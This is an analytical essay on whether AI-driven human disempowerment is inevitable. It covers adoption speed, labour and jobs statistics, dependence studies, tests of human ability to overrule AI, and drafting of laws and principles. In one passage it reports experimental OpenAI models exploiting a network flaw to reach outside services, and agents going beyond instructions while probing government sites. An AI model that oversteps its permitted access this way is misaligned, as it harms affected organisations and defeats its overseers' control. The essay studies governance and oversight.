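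### Whether slow adoption leaves time

The race argument and Mechanize's determinism both treat building advanced AI as the decisive step. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them. In their view, invention can be fast while the rest takes decades. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their makers couldn't safely let them learn by trial and error.

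*AI as Normal Technology* uses "normal" to compare AI to electricity, not to call it unimportant. Its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers build it. Employers, professions and legislators can therefore intervene at many points. If this is right, racing also gives less advantage than governments think, because a country that is six months ahead in the laboratory could still be years behind in putting AI to use.

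AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects most of this, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress is very fast.

So far, the role of AI in everyday life supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life", although he thinks it is the start of a revolution that could take a century. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

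Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions that could prove them wrong. For instance, they expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here, because extra time would do little to help voters if AI could persuade them to act against their own interests.

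An incident at OpenAI in 2026 is a problem for the claim that risk comes from deployment. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, unreleased experimental models exploited a flaw in the company's network to reach outside services, so slow adoption was no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that someone who uses AI for an attack doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise. Slow adoption probably gives people more time to deal with lost jobs and lost political influence than with misuse or loss of control. Harris's main argument is about jobs and influence, so slow adoption is a good reason to doubt his deadline of 12 to 24 months.

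The exception would be a sudden jump in what AI can do. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds unless the pattern is changed by something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. The 2025 essay said that AI development already relied heavily on AI, but that automation was more likely to increase gradually than through a sudden breakthrough.

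Open-ended research still seems hard to automate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that in one of their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Narayanan's exception therefore doesn't clearly apply yet, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests as models improve. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself.

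### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI paused development of its latest models twice within three months. As Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the first pause followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. The second came in September, as the company reviewed incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI said it would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards and expected to have to pause again. According to Radar Digital, the second pause lasted 11 days.

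According to the race argument, AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company that stops alone gets the worst result. These pauses are good evidence that a company can take short precautions that serve its own interests, but they don't show that any company would fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety. A company whose rivals are three months behind gives up only about an eighth of its lead by pausing for 11 days. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since agents that break into other organisations' computers could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. It resumed training its advanced models on 1 October.

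On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Over 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon said they agreed with Amodei (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

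In a prisoner's dilemma, every competitor prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Each can therefore sincerely ask everyone to slow down while continuing to race until the others do, so agreement among rivals doesn't mean the race is ending. Their statements are still useful to legislators, because a company that has publicly asked for a common limit will find it harder to lobby against one.

Amodei doesn't think companies can slow AI development by themselves. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubts it would last. He prefers measures to slow development worldwide, including national regulation, chip export controls, and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The limits on exports and distillation would mostly slow Anthropic's competitors,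 so he sacrifices little by supporting them, though that doesn't make them bad policy.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from one model's training data. If that made the model less useful to customers, Moonshot gave something up for safety, which would count against the claim that American caution is pointless because Chinese companies will accept no limits. But if a company lets anyone download such a model, users may be able to train some of the missing skill back in.

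Governments have promised more than they have done. According to Condon, Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot". He also suggested that he plans no crackdown of his own.

Trump apparently still thinks winning is worth a 4. The talks don't change that, but if a serious accident changes his mind, they might prove valuable because the two governments would already have people whose job is to talk about AI.

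The Trump administration has also tried to remove restraints on AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws his administration considered burdensome. The Senate had voted 99–1 that July against a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The order's supporters argue that dozens of conflicting state rules would help China win the AI race. Even if they are right, the order is evidence that the outcome isn't inevitable, because the president wouldn't need to stop states from regulating AI if competition already made regulation impossible. Some of the "default" path is therefore a policy that officials chose and could reverse.

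Events in 2026 suggest that companies and governments have room for talks and for precautions that require little sacrifice. No one knows yet whether they have room for restraint that requires major sacrifices, because no company or government has tried it.

### Inevitable, likely without action, or open

Harris says that people can clearly see an anti-human future coming and that "we could actually steer". These statements may contradict each other, depending on which of three claims he is making.

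An outcome is inevitable if nothing people could realistically do would make it much less likely. For example, action might lower its probability only from 90% to 85%. An outcome is likely without action if its probability is high when nobody intervenes and much lower when somebody does, as with a drop from 90% to 30%. It is open if the evidence doesn't support a confident estimate even for the case where nobody intervenes, so reasonable estimates might range from 20% to 80%. These percentages are invented for illustration.

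Barnett and colleagues think full automation is inevitable. Harris thinks disempowerment is likely without action, so he can consistently say both that the danger is clear and that it isn't too late. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to calling the future open. In their guide, they write that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess".

Whether the race is inevitable also depends on who is supposed to act. An engineer who resigns over safety will probably be replaced, so the race may be inevitable for her. A single company can do a little more, as OpenAI's pauses showed. The American and Chinese governments could stop most of the race if they acted together. People who call the race unstoppable often mean that nobody can stop it alone. That is true of a prisoner's dilemma, but the competitors may still be able to stop it together.

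Racing seems likely to continue over the next few years unless governments act, on present evidence. It is much less clear that racing will leave most people disempowered, because that also depends on how fast employers adopt AI, who owns it and how voters respond. Nothing in the history of technology or the events of 2026 justifies calling either outcome inevitable.

Calling the race inevitable can also help make it inevitable. If the competitors are in a stag hunt, each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A government whose advisers keep saying that nobody can stop the race will think that unlikely, and race. Individuals can react similarly. Narayanan says that many people in Silicon Valley have decided to build wealth as quickly as possible before their skills become irrelevant. That may be sensible for each of them, but it takes up time they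 could spend campaigning for rules. When Harris replaces "could" with "will", he risks encouraging the same reaction, unless his listeners also hear the condition he attaches to the prediction.

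## Measuring whether the path is anti-human

Harris's deadline for people to secure their political power falls between April 2027 and April 2028, so figures for late 2026 can already begin to test his forecast. Health and income have good statistics. Extinction isn't worth monitoring this way, because nobody could act on the result. No agency publishes a figure for disempowerment, so anyone judging the claim has to infer it from several partial measures. A measure is useful if it would probably differ depending on whether the claim is true, and much more useful if it changes while people can still respond.

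### The labour share

The labour share is a rough guide to workers' bargaining power. The December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.7% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau had put it at 53.0% a month earlier, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay as a share of the whole economy's income, which was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with that figure below half.

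Most of the decline happened before generative AI. The business measure was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, after decades at 60% to 65% (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much to blame weaker bargaining power, automation, or changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

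Barr's figures imply that the share has fallen 0.3 to 0.5 points a year since 2001. At that pace, it would be about 50% or 51% in 2031. A share of 48% would mean the decline had at least doubled in speed, which would support the claim. A share that held steady while AI use spread widely would count against it. But this measure could give very late warning, since in Restrepo's model pay can hold up until it drops suddenly.

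### Jobs, pay and layoffs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department lowered its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). Unemployment was still 4.0%, and average hourly pay was 3.0% higher than a year before, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, so payrolls may have grown. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Rising unemployment alongside growing output would be much better evidence for Harris than one month of job losses.

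The most quoted figure on AI and jobs is Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

The count records what companies announce, so it misses hiring freezes and jobs that stay empty after someone leaves. It can also be too high, because a company might blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or cut staff to pay for data centres. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 layoffs attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. It's hard to believe that AI replaced thirty times as many people in May as in October.

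Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, describes an October memo in which the bank warned that the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. But Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

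Layoff counts will probably be late as well. Companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, according to Goldman research in Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). In the next recession, they will be able to blame the recession for these layoffs, so a count of automation layoffs may miss them.

Low unemployment is also weaker evidence than it looks because most employers haven't adopted AI yet. Lichtenberg cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of American workplaces use it and 28.2% expect to within six months. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

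### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers respond to AI by hiring less, new entrants should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could do.

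Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they fired more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

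Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management argues that young people are struggling because employers are neither hiring nor firing much. That would explain why young people suffer most, since they are the ones looking for a first job, but not why the damage is worst in occupations exposed to AI. The technology industry's troubles don't fully explain the gap either, because it persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

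The better objections come from the paper itself. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

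### Replacement and augmentation in use

The same study has some of the best evidence on whether AI is replacing people or augmenting them. It uses an Anthropic index that sorts requests to Claude into those where the AI does the task and those where it helps a person do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where the AI mostly did the task, but employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where it mostly helped.

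In Anthropic's September 2025 release, AI did the task in about half of conversations on the consumer app, but in 77% of business use through its programming interface. If the business figure rose and hiring fell in the same occupations, that would support the claim, probably before the labour share moved. But the index covers only one company's models, and it tracks requests rather than jobs. AI can do a task without replacing anyone, such as translating a manual that nobody would have paid to translate. It can also help one worker in a way that leads to another losing their job, as the customer-support study suggested.

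### Dependence among users

Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found potential for disempowerment more often in those about relationships or health than in those about technical subjects. Some users called the AI "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

The researchers also tested a preference model, software that scores an AI's replies during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. So ordinary training may not reliably remove the problem.

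A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe cases of distorted beliefs made up one conversation in a thousand and were spread evenly across users, someone who started three conversations a day would have about one a year. If they were spread unevenly, a few people might have hundreds. The researchers looked at single conversations, mostly without seeing what users did next. Anthropic employees also led the study, which was of Anthropic's own product. A rising rate in random samples would support the claim, but the rise they found was among conversations that users had chosen to rate.

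*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants instead of users. Language models write realistic requests and grade the assistants' replies on six behaviours, including whether the assistant asks clarifying questions, corrects misinformation and leaves important decisions to the user. Assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. Developers could run the test before releasing a model, but it can't measure whether supportive replies make users more independent. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested.

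A more direct test is to take the AI away and see what people can still do. The Polish colonoscopy study did roughly this with doctors. Tax offices and courts could run similar tests on their staff. A loss of skill would matter most in work that people would need to take over again if they stopped using the AI.

### Whether people can still overrule it

If a standard prioritizes keeping the option to change course, people's ability to stop or overrule AI is the most important thing to measure, but it has the worst data. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 386 technology experts, and 56% expected a more advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. This is a forecast, and it is vague because it groups influence, such as a satnav's effect on a driver's route, with control.

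OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that a company can still stop training a model. Withdrawing a model that people already use can be harder. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 because users objected, which suggests that users' attachment to a model may become an obstacle to withdrawing it before any technical problem does.

Organisations often report how frequently staff overrule their software, but this figure is ambiguous. Suppose officials at a benefits office overturn 2% of an AI's decisions. The AI may be nearly always right, or the officials may be approving decisions without reading them. To find out, the office could slip in 100 decisions it knows are wrong. If officials catch 90 this year and 60 three years later, their oversight has weakened, even if they still overturn 2% overall. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. The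 office could also switch the AI off for a day without warning and count how many urgent cases staff still handle. These tests could give the earliest warning, because skills can fade long before anyone needs them.

Voters' influence over policy is harder to test. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 policy proposals from 1981 to 2002 with what Americans told pollsters they wanted. Once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, the average citizen's wishes had almost no effect. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. If researchers found voters powerless in the future, they would need to compare their results with a period before AI, or they might blame AI for a problem that predates it.

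### How the figures can mislead

A measure stops being informative once people gain by changing it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If a government taxed layoffs that companies attribute to AI, companies would attribute them to something else, and the count would fall even though no jobs had been saved. A developer could probably raise its score on HumanAgencyBench by training its model to end every reply with "but it's your decision". Planted errors are harder to game, as long as officials don't know which cases are fake.

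Averages can also hide the people who lose. In the ADP sample, total employment grew while young people's employment in exposed jobs shrank. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. The findings are compatible, since young people may have trouble getting hired while older people have more to lose from a layoff, but a reader who saw only one of them would overlook the other group. Nearly all these figures are also American, so they might not get worse if US companies replaced call centres in Manila with AI.

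Good economic news poses a different problem, because under the theory of disempowerment people can become more prosperous while losing influence, as in Restrepo's model. The latest American figures are a mild version of this. Real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.4%.

Rising wages therefore don't refute the claim. But believers can't treat poverty as confirmation and prosperity as irrelevant, or nothing would ever count against them. Invented probabilities show how to weigh the evidence. Suppose someone thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and expects wages to rise with probability 70% if it is true and 80% if it is false. If wages rise, that person's confidence should fall to

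0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.8) = 47%,

which is hardly a change. Now suppose officials would pass an unannounced shutdown test with probability 20% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false. If they pass, confidence should fall to 20%. Shutdown tests are worth paying for because the two sides expect different results.

### The readings in late 2026

The thresholds in this table are judgements, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

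| Measure | Latest reading | Would support the claim | Would count against it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 52.7%, a record low | 48% or less by 2031 | Steady while AI use doubles | Years |
| Unemployment and pay | 4.0% unemployed, hourly pay up 3.0% | Unemployment rises while output grows | Little change once most firms use AI (weak evidence) | Years |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | 208,000 in three and a half years | A large, lasting rise (weak evidence) | A fall (very weak evidence) | Probably until a recession |
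| Young workers in exposed jobs | 19% gap | The gap spreads to experienced workers | The gap closes as AI use grows | Months |
| AI doing tasks in place of people | 77% of business use of Claude's programming interface in 2025 | It rises and hiring falls in the same jobs | Hiring rises in those jobs | Early |
| Severe dependence | Under 1 in 1,000 Claude conversations for the commonest kind | The rate rises in random samples | The rate falls | Months |
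| Skill without AI | Polish doctors' detection rate fell from 28% to 22% | Similar losses in work people would need to take back | No loss in randomised trials | Early |
| Ability to stop or overrule AI | No general figure | Staff miss more planted errors or fail shutdown tests | Staff keep passing both | Earliest, if anyone tests it |

The gap among young workers and the doctors' loss of skill both favour the claim a little. Overall employment favours the sceptics, at least about timing. It would take an extraordinary change for most Americans to lose their bargaining power by April 2027. April 2028 is harder to rule out, because the employment figures mostly reflect older and weaker AI systems, in an economy where three quarters of workplaces don't use AI. The labour share has been falling for too long to favour either side. There is no general figure on overruling AI, so the chance of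 lasting disempowerment is about as uncertain as it was before.

### Findings that should change people's minds

People on both sides should commit themselves now, since almost any result will be easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose most American workplaces use AI by the end of 2030. A believer should then become much less confident if

- the gap among young workers has shrunk below 5% without the government paying firms to hire them;
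- officials in several large agencies catch planted errors as often as in 2026, and keep essential services running with the AI off;
- a legislature has imposed an expensive restriction on AI companies against their wishes, and the companies have obeyed it.

The findings about officials and legislatures should count for more than the one about jobs, because they test influence directly.

A sceptic should become much more worried if

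- experienced workers in exposed jobs develop a gap of 10% or more that appears in national surveys and remains after researchers allow for education;
- a public body decides to abandon an AI system and finds that it can't, because nobody left on the staff knows how to do the work;
- output recovers from the next recession, but two years later employment in exposed jobs is still far behind employment in other jobs.

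The comparison with other jobs is essential because employment can recover slowly even without AI. After the 2008 recession, American employment took more than six years to regain its earlier peak. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so anyone will be able to check most of the predictions about jobs. Nobody yet publishes a similar dashboard for planted errors or shutdown tests.

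## Writing the standard into laws and company rules

A failed shutdown test protects people only if a law or company rule requires someone to act on it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is the fullest attempt to list what such rules should contain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, published it in March 2026.

### Who wrote the Declaration

FLI held several drafting workshops, and in January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel to ratify the text. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. The organisations that drafted the text included a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, NBC News reported in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group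 calling for trustworthy tech*.

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had supported its earlier list of 23 principles, from a 2017 conference at Asilomar. FLI's Emilia Javorsky told Nguyen that leaving companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests dominate other meetings about AI. Excluding companies probably made agreement easier. Every principle won approval from at least 94% of attendees, though FLI had chosen them. But hardly anyone in the room would have to comply with the principles, so few had a reason to ask exactly what the principles required.

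Signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* commits people to very little. In the PDF version, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the preamble carries only FLI's name. That may be why Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, could sign a text that would prohibit superintelligence for now, although Microsoft is trying to build it. More than 900 individuals have signed. Fewer organisations have signed than the length of their list suggests, because it repeats several names and includes one called "Self".

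Some signatories attached reservations. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, added that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It had good reason to raise the subject, because the preamble condemns a "race to replace" but none of the principles directly limits the replacement of workers.

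The campaign has continued since March. The advocacy group Ekō is collecting signatures through the *Pro Human Declaration* and hopes to deliver a million to policymakers and executives. Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, in which more than 50 organisations plan to coordinate policy work and cooperate with countries other than the United States and China.

### Bans, duties, liability rules and aims

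The Declaration groups its 33 principles under five subjects: human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty, and company responsibility. A legislator also needs to know what kind of rule each principle would make. A ban forbids something, a duty requires something, a liability rule determines who pays or goes to prison afterwards, and an aim describes a goal without saying who must do what. Some principles could fit more than one row.

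| Kind of rule | Principles |
|---|---|
| Bans (9) | No Superintelligence Race; No Reckless Architectures; No Corporate Welfare; Avoid Societal Lock-In; Child Protection; Right to Grow; No Behavioral Addiction; No AI Personhood; Psychological Privacy |
| Duties (10) | Off-Switch; Independent Oversight; Capability Honesty; Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity; Data Rights and Privacy; Independent Safety Standards; Failure Transparency; AI Loyalty |
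| Liability rules (3) | No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability |
| Aims (11) | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; Meaningful Human Control; No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; Genuine Value Creation; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; Defense of Family and Community Bonds; Trustworthiness; Liberty; Avoiding Enfeeblement; No Regulatory Capture |

Perhaps a third of these principles could become law with little rewriting. "Off-Switch" requires powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let their operators "promptly shut them down". Once a legislature has set numerical thresholds for "powerful" and "promptly", an inspector can order a shutdown and time it. The main ambiguity concerns models that anyone can download. Each user can switch off their own copy, but nobody can switch off all of them, so whether the principle permits or bans such models depends on who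 counts as their "operators".

"No Liability Shield" has been law in California since January 2026. Defendants who developed or used an AI system can't escape liability there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. California also requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might be misled, which covers part of "No Deceptive Identity".

"Genuine Value Creation" asks developers to prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value". No inspector could test whether they had. A regulator might think a chess program solves no real problem, while its users would disagree. The principle could work as a condition on public money if the funder supplied the definition. A health ministry, for example, could fund only AI projects that name a disease and a measure of improvement.

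Several of the bans are less precise than they look. "No Reckless Architectures" forbids systems that can "autonomously self-improve". That might or might not cover a model that writes code for its successor while an engineer approves each change, a distinction that matters a great deal to companies that work this way. A regulator enforcing the superintelligence ban would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had finished building it.

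### Other attempts

Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* has only seven principles, but two of them cover subjects that the Declaration largely omits. One is that AI should not automate away meaningful work, and the other calls for internationally agreed limits. In the Center's podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, policy analyst Pete Furlong explains that the Center pairs each principle with changes to norms, laws and product design because each kind of change makes the others easier. For instance, a norm against chatbots that pose as friends could create demand for a law, which would then change what companies build. The Roadmap is a set of recommendations that nobody is required to follow.

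Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft set of rules for the company's own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to use the 37-page draft in developing models from 2027. Suleyman compared it to a constitution for future models in a Reuters interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The education technology magazine THE Journal reported in September that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

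That last rule is more concrete than most of the Declaration, and testers could check it by giving a model tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule. But Microsoft can rewrite the code at any time, and the code gives customers harmed by a disobedient model no new right to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission could still act against Microsoft if it advertised the code and ignored it, because the agency can pursue companies whose public promises deceive consumers.

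The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims in Article 1, and its preamble describes AI as a tool for people. The Act never defines "human-centric", so no authority can fine a company merely because its product doesn't fit that description, though judges may use the stated purpose to interpret other provisions.

Article 14 contains the enforceable duties. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output, and stop them with a button or similar control. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027. Putting the aim in the purpose clause and the duties in separate articles is sensible,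 and legislators could treat the Declaration's eleven aims the same way. However, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work once a system is stopped.

American states have mostly started with personhood, the legal status that lets a human being or a company own property, make contracts and sue. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny it to AI, and Utah's also denies it to land, plants and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI non-sentient and bar it from marrying or serving as a company director. Harris says in the Center's podcast that nine states have introduced such bills.

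A ban on AI personhood is easy to enforce, since courts and officials only have to refuse a status that no AI has yet. But it does little to prevent disempowerment, because an AI can run a benefits office without having any rights. Companies may also offer a way around the ban. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could let software control a limited liability company with no human members. The AI would then make decisions for a company that is itself a legal person. Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors would address part of this gap, and is probably more useful than its proposed ban on AI spouses.

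The Declaration's personhood principle also forbids designing AI that would deserve personhood, which nobody can enforce without a theory of moral standing.

### Choices a drafter has to make

A legislature can forbid an outcome or require a procedure. "No Behavioral Addiction" forbids an outcome and lets companies find the cheapest way to avoid it. Forbidding an outcome works well for harms that a court can measure and make someone pay for, but badly for an irreversible loss of control, because by the time anyone could prove the loss, no court might be able to reverse it. Procedures such as safety testing apply earlier, but a company can complete every step and still release something dangerous.

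The legislature must also decide who has the burden of proof. Under American law, a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the government generally has to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale. The Declaration would treat chatbots like medicines. It would be stricter with superintelligence, which would need both "broad scientific consensus" and public support. No company could obtain those on its own, so in practice the ban could last for decades. Putting the burden on developers makes sense where a mistake would be permanent, but it would be wasteful for a spelling checker, which people can stop using.

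With fixed thresholds, companies know in advance which rules apply to them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But as training becomes more efficient, equally capable models will fall below that threshold. The Declaration would instead require independent review of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". This could cover an efficient but dangerous model, but developers will say that control over their own systems is obvious. The EU's solution seems better than either approach alone, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company with a model above it can argue that the model doesn't.

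Companies could judge their own compliance because they know their systems best, but they also profit from a favourable judgement. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Voters seem to want somebody else to decide, though whom they prefer depends on the options they are given. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for Harvard wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. A legislature could satisfy both preferences by having an agency set the rules and independent inspectors run the tests.

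Principles will also conflict. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot company to delete his conversations and dies a week later. "Data Rights and Privacy" supports the deletion, while "Failure Transparency" requires that his parents be able to learn what the chatbot told him. The Declaration doesn't rank its principles, so a judge would have to guess which one prevails. Microsoft ranks its own, which produces quick answers but lets a minor concern under a higher principle override a serious one under a lower principle. If only preventing irreversible loss of control has strict priority, a statute can settle the other conflicts one at a time. In this case, it could require companies to keep deleted conversations under seal for two years and allow only a court to open them.

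### A clause on irreversible loss of control

Of the 33 principles, "Avoid Societal Lock-In" is closest to the priority on being able to change course. It forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". A first attempt to turn it into law might read:

> No one may develop or use AI in a way that causes people to lose control irreversibly.

This forbids an outcome, so a prosecutor could act only when it was too late. It also doesn't say what control is or which people must have it. A second version fixes these problems by covering less:

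> No operator may let an AI system run an essential service unless the operator's staff can stop the system and run the service without it.

This version applies before any harm occurs, and it names who must comply. It also replaces "control" with two abilities that an inspector can check, and adds the one that Article 14 leaves out. But the operator still judges its own staff, who may be capable this year and out of practice in three years' time. The system's supplier might also refuse to help with the changeover. A third version deals with those weaknesses:

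> An operator must have a licence before it lets an AI system run an essential service. To get the licence, and to renew it each year, the operator must show an independent inspector that its staff can stop the system within ten minutes and keep the service above a legal minimum for two weeks. The inspector chooses the date, and the staff must do both without help from the system or its supplier.

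The licence puts the burden of proof on the operator, and the inspector makes the judgement instead of the operator. Unannounced yearly tests would reveal fading skills. The numbers would have to vary, since ten minutes is much too slow for air traffic control.

The clause would cost money. For example, a benefits office might have needed 200 staff before AI and only 20 now. If the legal minimum is a quarter of the normal workload, enough for urgent cases, the office needs 50 people who can do the work by hand, 30 more than it would otherwise employ. At $60,000 each, those 30 cost $1.8 million a year, a sixth of the $10.8 million that AI could have saved.

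An EU regulation on digital resilience is a precedent for rules of this kind. Since January 2025, it has required banks to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how they would leave their suppliers of critical technology.

Even the third version has gaps. An office could have an official sign every decision and claim that the AI wasn't running anything. The law could respond by treating a service as AI-run if its staff miss more than a set share of planted errors. Fifty hospitals might each pass the test by relying on the same agency nurses, who couldn't work in all fifty at once, so inspectors would sometimes need to test many operators together. The clause also doesn't apply to a model that escapes its developer's control before it runs any service, so rules about training would have to cover that case. Harris suggests in the Center's podcast that companies should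 not put AI into sensitive infrastructure until someone has verified that people can control it, which leaves the same gap.

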